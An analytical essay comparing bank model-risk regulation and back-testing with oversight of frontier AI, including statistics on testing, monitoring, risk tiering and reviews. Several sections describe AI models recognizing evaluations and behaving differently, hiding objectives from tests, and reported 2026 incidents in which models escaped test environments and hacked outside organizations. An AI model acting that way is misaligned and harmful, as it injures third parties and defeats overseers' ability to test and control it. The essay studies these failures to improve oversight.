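Each day, the bank estimates a loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in 100, called the value at risk (VaR). It then compares the VaR with what its traders made or lost. A day with a loss bigger than the VaR is called an exception. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

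Under the 1996 rules, a bank's capital requirement for trading losses was three times its VaR, and the multiplier rose if there were too many exceptions. The last three columns of the table give the chance that a model falls in each zone if its VaR really covers 99%, 98% or 97% of days.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Covers 99% (accurate) | Covers 98% | Covers 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
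| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | Under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

An accurate model falls outside the green zone by chance about 11% of the time. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250−*k*), where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding this up for zero to four exceptions gives an 89.2% chance of staying in the green zone.

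The test also passes some bad models. A model that covers only 97% of days stays in the green zone about one time in eight, even though an accurate VaR would be almost 25% higher if trading results follow a normal distribution. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a single exception counted as a failure, supervisors would catch nearly every bad model but would also reject 92% of accurate ones.

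More data would help. Over 1,000 trading days, a cut-off of 15 exceptions would wrongly flag about 8% of accurate models and miss about 10% of models that cover only 98% of days. But collecting that much data takes four years, and by then the bank has probably changed the model.

The committee dealt with the uncertainty by making the response depend on the strength of the evidence. A bank in the yellow zone must hold more capital unless it can show that its model is sound, and in the red zone the increase is nearly automatic. The committee's list of possible causes starts with simple errors, such as dividing by 250 instead of 225, much like the mistake in JPMorgan's spreadsheet. The committee admitted that the test was limited and imperfect but preferred it to relying on judgment alone.

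The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, keep the three zones. The multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2, so a bank in the red zone still needs a third more capital than one in the green zone. Banks also have to count exceptions twice, once with their actual results and once with the results they would have had without the day's trading, and use the higher count. Otherwise fees and profits from that trading could hide a bad model.

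This back-test meets all three conditions for substantive oversight. Everyone knows beforehand what counts as a bad result, the result is based on real losses, and a bad result costs the bank money. The cost is also small enough for a supervisor to impose without closing the trading desk, unlike the pause that Anthropic's old policy would have required.

### How banks gamed the outcome tests

A bank that is short of capital can lower its capital requirement today by reporting a lower VaR. If this leads to more exceptions, the penalty comes months later, when the bank may have recovered. If markets stay calm, there may be no exceptions.

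In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) looked for this in 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013, taken from the reports of 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe. Their method relies on the fact that an accurate model should produce exceptions at the same rate however risky the bank's trades are, because riskier trades should lead to a higher VaR. The bank's capital shouldn't affect the rate either.

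The researchers compared each bank with itself over time and removed the effect of anything that affected all the banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, was one standard deviation lower, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. They estimate that such a bank was underreporting its risk by about 20%, which cut its capital requirement for trading by a fifth.

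Poor modeling could explain this only if a bank's models got worse just after it lost capital. That might have happened in the financial crisis, when badly prepared banks could have lost money and misjudged risk at the same time, so another test used the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with at most three exceptions in the past three quarters could expect to finish the year in the green zone, and had a reason to report cautiously to stay there. A bank with four to eight was probably heading for the yellow zone anyway, so it had less reason to be cautious. In the next quarter, the first group averaged 0.28 exceptions and the second averaged 2.38.

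Begley and colleagues argue that model quality is unlikely to change so sharply between three exceptions and four. That seems reasonable, though the yellow group had only 24 observations. A bank with more past exceptions probably does have a somewhat worse model, but the difference was about as large when they compared only banks with two to seven past exceptions, which makes worse models a less likely explanation.

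Their data also show that a clean record in good times can mean little. An accurate model should have about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. From 2002 to 2006 the banks averaged 0.09, so supervisors would have seen nearly perfect results, but from 2007 to 2009 they averaged 1.52.

Banks' models of loan losses had a similar problem. International rules introduced in 2007 let banks with approved models use their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default within a year. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied the 45 German banks that chose this approach in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*.

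The banks moved their loans to the new rules in stages, so the same company could have loans from two banks, one under the new rules and one still under the old. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default, but only the bank under the new rules could hold less capital by estimating low. Its estimate was 22% to 29% lower on average. Yet the banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans under the new rules, which suggests that they knew about the risk. If they had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

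German supervisors had approved all these models, and the banks had to validate them every year and adjust any whose estimates didn't match actual defaults. The estimates were still too low in every year of the study, which ended in 2012. Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. Estimates for existing loans didn't drop when the loans came under the new rules, and the errors were worst for loans the banks made afterward. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found a related pattern among banks that had lent jointly to the same borrowers. The banks with less capital reported lower risk.

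The outcome tests didn't stop banks from underreporting risk, but the researchers could detect the underreporting by comparing the banks' reported numbers with what happened next. A similar study of AI companies would be very hard, because most safety frameworks contain no number to compare with outcomes.

### Harms that are common enough to count

A bank gets 250 results a year to test a model against, while a popular AI product can produce millions of conversations in a day. So for common harms, such as deleted files, leaked personal data or purchases the user didn't ask for, outcomes analysis could work better in AI than in banking.

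Suppose a company predicts that its coding agent will delete files without permission in at most one session in 10,000. After release, it checks 250,000 randomly chosen sessions, as many results as a bank would need centuries to collect. If the prediction is right, the company should find no more than about 25 cases. If it finds 60, luck can't explain the difference, and the company knows within days that its testing was too optimistic.

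An AI agent's failures are harder to count than a bank's trading losses. A loss appears in the bank's accounts, but somebody has to decide whether the user wanted a file deleted. The company would probably use another AI model to check the sessions. If the checker missed half of the failures, the count would be 30 instead of 60, and the agent would seem to be performing almost as predicted. The company can estimate how often the checker misses failures by adding sessions with known failures to the sample and seeing how many it finds.

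Some harms also happen where the company can't see them. A user may follow bad medical advice weeks later, or send a fraudulent email from another program. Hospitals, banks and the police may learn of some of these harms, but often won't know which model was involved.

### What 10,000 clean tests can prove

Catastrophes are too rare to count, so companies test for warning signs, such as a safeguard that fails. Suppose a company tests a safeguard 10,000 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which is 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. The company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but it can't rule out a rate just under that.

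By the statisticians' rule of three, if a model passes *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, there could still be up to 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. To lower that limit to one expected failure, the company would need 300 million clean tests. Most failures would do no harm, since few people who get past a filter could carry out an attack, but one failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

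We would learn even less by waiting to see whether a catastrophe occurs. Even if the chance of one were as high as 10% a year, there would be a 35% chance of getting through ten years without one. Companies also replace their models every few months, so ten safe years would be little evidence of the latest model's safety.

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. If a company makes 10,000 test questions by rewording the same 50, it may have little more than 50 real trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 6%. The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which they rarely are. Skilled testers learn more from each attempt to break a safeguard than from an ordinary conversation, so 10,000 failed attacks are better evidence than 10,000 harmless questions. But the company can't turn that result into a failure rate, because nobody knows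 how future attackers will compare with the testers.

### When a model recognizes the test

Tests can differ from real use because customers ask for things the testers didn't think of, or give the model longer tasks and more tools. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which is a newer problem. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. These signs don't prove that the model behaved better as a result. But if a model behaves well only in tests, running more of them will give the same misleading result, and the limit of 3 in 10,000 will apply only to testing.

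Banks face a different form of this problem. Developers can adjust a credit score until it passes the validators' tests, but the score is calculated the same way in those tests as it is for customers.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. They call a safety claim fragile, even if it is true, when outsiders can't reproduce the check or the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

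A review of 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks concluded that many rely on claims outsiders can't currently verify. It argues that outsiders should examine the inside of a model as well as its answers. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical test for a pattern in the model's internal activity. In one experiment the review cites, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

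That result would be excellent for choosing which answers to investigate, but less useful as proof that an answer is deceptive. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, about 99 of every 100 flagged answers will be honest. The researchers also had access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually don't get.

Some people object that better tests of behavior, together with safety cases, can give good enough estimates, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu accept this for narrow claims about what a model can do, but reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how frontier AI fails. Others say that methods for looking inside models are too immature, and could produce claims that are just as fragile but look more scientific. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection to their proposal. They suggest a voluntary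 trial in which outsiders would have to reproduce three kinds of internal evidence, with minimum standards fixed beforehand and the result published even if the attempt failed. If this didn't work, they would want governments to ask for more modest claims.

Another objection is that a company can limit the damage without knowing whether its model has hidden objectives. It could restrict the model's access and monitor its actions to catch bad behavior. The paper responds that this is a different question, and that laws often concern the model itself. But the objection seems stronger than the paper allows when the goal is to prevent harm. A company can test its monitoring by having people or other models attempt forbidden actions and counting how many the monitors miss. That gives it a failure rate, which it can't get for hidden objectives.

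The paper also seems to overstate what some laws require. California's act, for instance, doesn't require a company to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. The paper distinguishes between satisfying a law and proving that a model is safe, and its warning is most useful for readers who would treat passing a set of tests as proof of safety.

### The 2026 escapes

In July 2026, two disclosures gave outsiders some real outcomes to compare with the companies' documents. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, which had begun during a cybersecurity evaluation, and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic then searched its own test records and disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three outside organizations (Anthropic, 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our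 cybersecurity evaluations*).

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six were involved in the intrusions, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. The earliest activity was in April. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reported that neither Anthropic nor the three organizations noticed anything at the time.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that checked 10,000 runs would have had a 65% chance of finding nothing. This estimate is rough because the six runs belonged to three incidents and probably weren't independent, and many of the other runs may have had no route to the internet. Still, a company could check thousands of runs, find nothing, and miss a problem that had already affected three organizations.

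Part of this was foreseeable. Anthropic's compliance framework and the EU Code both cover hacking, and the Code also covers escape from human control, so the models' ability to hack should not have surprised anyone who had read these documents.

Predicting that a model can hack is different from predicting that it will escape a test and do so. No published framework or system card seems to have estimated how often that would happen or how long staff would take to notice. Any risk report that Anthropic published between April and late July couldn't have mentioned its incidents, because the company didn't know about them. The public can't check whether its confidential summaries for California discussed the danger of escapes during testing.

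The documents may also have focused on the wrong stage. Safety documents mostly describe the risk after release and use tests as evidence about it, but in these cases the danger came from the tests themselves. OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the behavior as unsafe, which implies that they weren't protecting the test. A system card could therefore have described those guardrails accurately without warning of the incident.

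The incidents changed what the companies do. OpenAI's plan includes stronger barriers around its research systems, more monitoring of models' reasoning and a central team for responding to incidents. Anthropic temporarily halted training and tightened its security, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of incidents. Both companies could presumably have taken many of these precautions earlier if their own risk assessments had given them strong enough reason.

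The European Commission may decide whether they should have. It has asked the companies, among other things, whether the breaches affected any organizations in the EU. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the incidents could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research, and that a decision on whether to open formal investigations could slip to January. If the Commission does investigate, and if the Act covers these tests, officials could ask what each company had written about escapes before July. That would be a kind of back-test, though of only a few events.

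### What could take the place of a back-test?

Incident reports are the most obvious source of data on outcomes, but the number of reports depends on how hard people look. Anthropic would have reported no incidents if it hadn't searched its records, and it searched them because OpenAI had disclosed a hack. A company that looks carefully may seem more dangerous than one that doesn't look. Reports are more useful if they also give the number of runs examined and explain the search, as Anthropic's did. Anthropic searched specifically for models that had reached the internet from test environments, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), so its review doesn't show how many other kinds of problem the same records contain.

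Near misses happen more often than serious incidents, so they can give earlier warning. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI described a smaller case in which an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused the model. If one escape in 20 leads to a break-in, a company with ten escapes a month has about one break-in every two months. It could detect a rise in escapes well before it had enough break-ins to show a trend.

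Counting near misses works only if they have the same causes as the serious incidents. A company could block the most common kind of escape, cut its count by 90% and leave the most dangerous kind untouched. It can also reduce the count by defining an escape more narrowly. Someone outside the company should probably write the definition, and it shouldn't change just after a quarter with a high count.

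Monitoring real use avoids some of the problems with testing, because there is no test for the model to detect. It can also find harms that nobody thought to test for. But it finds them only after release, when people may already have been hurt, and it misses some. It works best as a check on an earlier prediction, since a company that made no prediction can call almost any number of incidents acceptable.

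The closest equivalent to the Basel back-test would be to have companies make forecasts and score them later. Before a release, a company could estimate the probability that outsiders will find a general way around its filters within 90 days, that a model will reach the internet from a closed test, or that a new kind of misuse will force it to change a safeguard. None of these events is a catastrophe, but a company that repeatedly forecasts them badly probably doesn't understand its catastrophic risk well either.

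The outcome of a single forecast proves little, because an event with a 5% probability sometimes happens. Suppose that over two years a company makes 40 forecasts at 5% each. About two of the events should occur. If the events are independent and the forecasts are right, the chance of eight or more is less than one in 1,000. If eight did occur, the company's next risk report would deserve much less trust. A regulator could treat the company like a bank in the yellow zone, perhaps by requiring it to show that its methods are sound or accept more outside testing before its next release.

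Companies would try to game this too. They could choose easy questions or word their forecasts vaguely enough to argue afterward about whether the event happened. They also control some of the outcomes, and might look less hard for events they had called unlikely. A regulator could reduce these problems by choosing the questions, giving every company the same ones and appointing someone else to judge the answers. The bank studies suggest it should also avoid letting a low forecast save the company money immediately, for instance by letting it skip a safeguard, when the penalty for being wrong arrives a year later, because forecasts will then tend to be too low.

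Outsiders can also repeat a company's tests with new questions its staff haven't seen. Suppose the company reports that its filter blocked 98% of 1,000 harmful requests. Outsiders write another 1,000 requests to the same specification, and the filter blocks 90%. That difference is far too big to be chance, so either the company adjusted its filter to its own test requests or the new ones were harder. If the rate drops like this for three models in a row, readers can discount the company's results.

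Such a blind re-test hides the questions from the company's staff, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. The outsiders could make detection harder by using requests from real conversations, if the users agreed. But those conversations would include very few of the dangerous requests that matter most, so the outsiders would have to write the rest themselves.

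## Does matching scrutiny to risk keep oversight serious?

Matching scrutiny to risk, called proportionality, helps keep oversight serious when reviewers have more to check than they have time for, as bank validators do. But it also gives model owners a reason to argue that their models aren't risky. US bank regulators put proportionality at the center of their new guidance in April 2026, but said they wouldn't criticize banks for ignoring the guidance. AI developers have far fewer models than banks, so they have less need to sort models by risk than to sort the claims they make about each model, the ways people use it and the changes they make to it.

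### What a bank gains by sorting its models

Banks sort models by materiality, meaning how much depends on them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which bankers call SR 26-2, divides materiality into exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's decisions, which a bank can often measure by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. A model that helps the bank manage its financial risk matters more than one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch. The bank considers both materiality and the model's inherent risk, which rises with complexity, poor data and the number of assumptions.

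Suppose a bank has 400 models and 12,000 hours of review time a year. If it treats all models alike, each gets 30 hours, or less than a working week. If it gives its 20 critical models 300 hours each, they use up 6,000 hours, which leaves about 16 hours for each of the other 380.

To see what the bank gives up, suppose also that one model in ten has a serious flaw. Every 75 hours of review halves the chance that a flaw survives in a critical model. Ordinary models are less complicated, so every 15 hours does the same.

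| | Hours per critical model | Hours per ordinary model | Critical flaws missed | Ordinary flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 30 | 30 | 1.5 of 2 | 9.5 of 38 |
| Sorted | 300 | 16 | 0.1 of 2 | 18 of 38 |

Sorting models by risk nearly doubles the number of flaws that reviewers miss in ordinary models. The bank benefits only if a flaw in a critical model costs more than about six times as much as a flaw in an ordinary one. That's probably true at most banks, but anyone who only counted missed flaws would think the reviews had got worse.

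The choice of tier also becomes one of the most important decisions in the process. If the bank wrongly puts a critical model in the lower tier, the model gets 16 hours of review and a flaw survives 86% of the time instead of 6%. The model's owner would usually prefer the lower tier because it means less work and an earlier launch, so someone else should assign the tier, and validators should be able to challenge it.

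A model's risk tier can become outdated within months. The portfolio behind JPMorgan's London Whale losses, for example, tripled in three months. SR 26-2 lets a bank do little with an immaterial model beyond keeping it on a list, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make it material. The bank could set those conditions in advance, for instance by requiring a model to move up a tier once its portfolio passes $5 billion. Otherwise, someone has to notice the growth and persuade the bank to move the model up. The regulators also want banks to consider their models together, since 50 minor models that rely on the same forecast of house prices can all fail at once.

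### What SR 26-2 changed

Proportionality predates the 2026 guidance. The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter called materiality "an important consideration" and accepted that a bank with less at stake might need a simpler approach. But Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the old guidance offered no method for judging materiality. SR 26-2 added one and removed much of the detail on other topics.

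| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to produce estimates | Only complex methods, and not simple spreadsheet arithmetic or fixed rules with no such theory behind them |
| Which banks | No minimum size at the Federal Reserve or OCC; the FDIC later set $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
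| How often to review | Every model at least once a year | No set interval |
| Independence | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Enough independence to stay objective; quality depends on rigor "rather than on organizational structure" |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Ignoring the guidance | Formally nonbinding, but tied to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for that |

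The new definition should spare banks from writing validation reports on trivial calculations. But people may read the exception for spreadsheets too broadly. JPMorgan's spreadsheet-based value-at-risk model would still count as a model under SR 26-2, because it used statistical theory to estimate losses. A manager who wanted to avoid a review might still claim the exception by calling it a spreadsheet.

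Under the 2011 letter, the annual review was less demanding than many people assumed. It had to establish whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was enough, but it didn't have to repeat the full validation. SR 26-2 drops even that shorter review as a general expectation, and lets timing depend on the model's purpose, how often the bank changes it and what data are available. Banks should still normally validate a model before using it, but they can use it first if there is "an urgent business need", which JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office would surely have claimed. In such cases the regulators want the bank to tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use, which would have helped at JPMorgan if enforced.

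A separate validation department doesn't guarantee a good review. The hypothetical 80-page checklist report could have come from an independent department. But an examiner can see who a validator reports to much more easily than how hard the validator thought. The new guidance still calls for effective challenge but explains less about how a bank should arrange it.

Some of the cuts affected more than paperwork. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, reports that the detailed passages on early-warning measures, overrides and checking computer code are gone. These checks can reveal that a model has stopped working. Equifax's wrong credit scores, for example, came from a change to code. Outcomes analysis remains one of the three parts of validation, but banks now get less advice on how to do it. The OCC also withdrew its examiners'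 handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scores.

### Does this cure box-ticking?

The best evidence that the old system encouraged ritual comes from small banks. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks, which it defines as having up to $30 billion in assets, that its guidance didn't require them to validate their models every year. The 2011 guidance described full validation "at some fixed interval" as generally good practice, and people sometimes took that to mean annually. Small banks had run full validations every year, or set up their own modeling teams in case a vendor's model became unavailable, without considering whether their risks justified it. The OCC promised not to criticize a community bank solely for how often or how extensively it validated, as long as the bank's decision was reasonable.

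The OCC was justifying a change it wanted to make, and it didn't say how many banks had done unnecessary validations. Some of those validations may have found real flaws. Still, such validations are what we would expect if banks were validating mainly to satisfy examiners. The law firm Davis Polk says examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group, complained that supervisors interpreted the guidance inconsistently, which would give banks a good reason to document everything because they couldn't predict what an examiner would ask for.

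Removing that fear could improve reviews even if banks spend less on them. In the earlier example, the validator spent 10 of 100 hours on analysis, and a serious flaw survived 71% of the time. If the bank cuts the review to 50 hours but spends 30 of them on analysis, the flaw survives 35% of the time. If it cuts the review to 15 hours and spends five on analysis, the flaw survives 84% of the time. The result depends on whether the bank already wanted the analysis.

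Critics of the new guidance have reason to doubt that every bank will match scrutiny to risk. The studies of bank capital found that banks understated their risk more when capital was scarce, even while supervisors were checking their models. A bank short of capital is therefore unlikely to use its new freedom to look harder for bad news. Validators may also no longer be able to tell a powerful manager that the examiner would object.

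The regulators did keep some power to act. A footnote in SR 26-2 allows supervisory action over violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's promise in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is also slightly narrower. It says that non-compliance "alone" won't lead to criticism, so an examiner could presumably still mention it alongside another problem. But calling a practice unsafe is a much more serious step than telling a bank that its back-test is out of date, so examiners will probably save it for bad cases. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap other recent policies that make supervisory criticism harder.

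The case for dropping the annual schedule seems much stronger than the case for dropping criticism. Regulators weakened the pressure over both missing signatures and shallow analysis, when they could have told examiners to ignore the signatures and keep objecting to shallow analysis. Anthropic faced a similar problem two months earlier, when it dropped a promise to pause that had given its staff a reason to play down danger. It's too soon to see the effect on banks. A researcher could look for it by comparing how many models validators restricted, and how many hours they spent on analysis, before and after April 2026.

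### The missing guidance on AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text and code, and agentic AI, which can act on its own. The regulators' reason was that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Excluding them is hard to reconcile with sorting models by how much depends on them. The guidance would cover an older statistical model that helped a bank decide on business loans, but not a language model doing the same job. The bank would still have to control the language model under its general risk management.

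According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC wrote in May that banks might consider using AI systems for "material financial decisions". The regulators went further than at least one bank lobby had asked, since the Consumer Bankers Association had wanted the old principles to apply to AI, with clearer and more consistent interpretation.

Two opinion pieces in American Banker disagreed about what the exclusion meant. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old framework fitted large language models badly but argues that removing it without a replacement was dangerous. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* explains the exclusion as a response to technology that was changing too fast for a fixed framework. Both can be right, because a framework that would soon be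 out of date is a problem, and so is a year in which banks start using AI for important decisions with little guidance.

In April the regulators promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI. The request was still only planned on July 9, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA. There was no sign of it by early December.

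By June, examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, an umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners could use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general wanted Congress to reverse the federal approach of leaving agents out. In July, however, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for lighter oversight of smaller institutions, according to Randall's *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (2026).

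On November 4 the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title is the agency's new name for AI, following an executive order. The framework suggests sorting AI by what could happen if it fails, how much it can do without a person, and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. For example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents (OCC, 2026).

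This is a better way to sort AI than leaving out the newest kinds, but it doesn't bind banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no new expectations for them. Banks now know some of what examiners may ask about their AI, but not which answers would be unacceptable.

### How AI laws choose whom to cover

AI laws sort developers mostly by computing power and revenue. California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the company also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York uses the same figures, and Illinois also sorts by computing power and revenue. The EU, which has no revenue test, presumes that a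 model poses a "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is well over the European threshold but well under the Californian one.

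Training compute is only a rough guide to danger. A company can train a small model on a large model's answers and get much of the large model's ability with far less computing. It can also make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem. Revenue is an even weaker guide. It shows whether a company can afford a compliance department, but a start-up with rich investors and no product could build a dangerous model and face only California's lighter duties.

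California's computing threshold covers models used only inside a company, because it applies as soon as training starts. But the company doesn't have to publish a report until it releases the model. Before then, the state gets a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, and the public may not know the model exists. In Europe, the legal dispute over this summer's hacks is partly about how far the AI Act applies before a model is released.

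The main defense of these thresholds is that it's hard for developers to dispute whether they've crossed them, whereas employers could easily decide that New York City's hiring law didn't apply to them. If a law covered only "dangerous" models, developers would argue that theirs were safe, even though the oversight is supposed to determine whether they are.

Simple thresholds work best with some way to add the cases they miss. SR 26-2 allows for smaller banks with unusually risky models, and the European Commission can designate a model below its computing threshold. California's officials can't do the same, although a state agency must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. Even a perfect threshold would only determine which companies and models the law covers, not what a reviewer should examine first.

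### Sorting claims instead of models

A bank sorts its models into tiers because it has hundreds of them. If an AI company had four large models and the invented bank's 12,000 hours of reviewers' time, each model would get 3,000 hours, ten times as many as each of the bank's critical models. Sorting those four models wouldn't save much time, and it could do harm if the company used a low tier as an excuse to skip testing.

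But time is short again once a reviewer starts work on one of the models. A claim about the model deserves the most time when great harm could follow if it were false and the company's decision to release the model depends on it. Suppose the company's documents make 150 claims. Dividing the time equally would give each claim 20 hours, so the reviewer would spend as long checking that the model translates well into Portuguese as checking that the filter blocks requests for help with nerve agents.

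The same model also carries different risks in different uses. It might answer questions in a chat window, make purchases for customers, or assist the company's researchers, with access to the code that trains its successor. The OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster summarizes it, lists factors that would be useful here, including how much the system can do alone, what it has permission to reach, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The research assistant might then get the closest review even though it has the fewest users.

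AI companies can't copy the banks' method exactly. A bank knows the size of a loan portfolio before it validates the model, but an AI company may not know how dangerous a model is until it has tested it. Every new model therefore needs some broad testing before anyone decides where to look harder. Reviewers should also keep some hours free for dangers that aren't in any claim, because a schedule based only on ranking known claims leaves no time for them. Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had no process for finding such dangers.

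The developer will also learn which claims get little attention. Random checks can help, because the developer can't tell beforehand which claims are safe to neglect. Suppose a reviewer examines the 30 most important claims in full and picks 12 of the other 120 at random. If ten of those 120 are false, the reviewer has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one.

The number of models poses some difficulty for AI companies, because they release small versions, specialized versions and frequent updates, and customers adapt them further. Most are variations on a few large models, though, so the main question is how much has changed since someone last reviewed the original.

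### Reviewing a model that keeps changing

An annual review is too infrequent for a model that changes every few weeks. If a company makes a significant change every four weeks, an annual auditor will have 13 versions to review, most of them no longer in use. The audit can still show whether the company followed its procedures, but it will come too late to affect most of the releases.

Repeating a full review after every change isn't practical either. The EU Code treats 20 working days, or four weeks, as enough for most tests, so the company would finish testing one version just as the next was ready. Fixed schedules can also distract people from the risk, as Anthropic found with its three-month testing interval.

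Reviews could instead depend on the size of the change. The OCC's framework suggests that banks reassess an AI system before they start using it and again after a material change. It also lets banks adjust the frequency and independence of reviews based on how fast the system changes. California similarly requires a new report when a company releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. But the company decides what counts as substantial, and explains how in its own framework, so it will be tempted to call a change minor when it is in a hurry.

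Many small changes can also add up to a large one. Suppose a company's filter blocks 98% of harmful test requests, and the company repeats the full review whenever an update lowers that figure by more than two percentage points. Ten successive updates each lower it by one point. None of them triggers a review, but the filter now blocks only 88% and lets through six times as many harmful test requests. If the company had compared each update with the last fully reviewed version instead of the previous update, the third update would have triggered a review.

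An AI company could run short automatic tests after every update, much as a bank monitors a model between validations. Equifax's scoring error lasted about three weeks. An annual review would almost certainly have missed it, but comparing scores before and after the code change could have caught it the same day. Developers will get used to any fixed set of tests, so the AI company would still need occasional full reviews with new questions. It could set a maximum time between full reviews, perhaps six months, in case the automatic tests miss a gradual change.

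Some changes can't wait for a review. If a company finds a model leaking customers' passwords, it should fix the problem at once and check the fix afterward. A competitor's launch doesn't make it safer to release an untested model, however urgent the release is for the company. A sensible rule would let staff quickly remove an ability or tighten a safeguard but require a review before they give the model new tools or permissions.

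That rule should apply inside the company as well. Reviews timed around a release would have come too late for the OpenAI and Anthropic hacks that began in testing. Those models needed a review before anyone ran hacking tests in an environment where a model could reach the internet.

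## What gives a reviewer the power to change a decision?

Reviewers can change a decision when they have the incentive, competence and influence that bank regulators ask for in "effective challenge" of a bank's models. In an experiment in India, auditors lied much less about factory pollution once the factories no longer chose or paid them. US banks whose risk managers had higher rank and better pay did better in the 2008 financial crisis. Frontier AI companies have begun using outside reviewers, but the companies still mostly choose these reviewers and decide what they may see.

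### How Gujarat's pollution auditors became more honest

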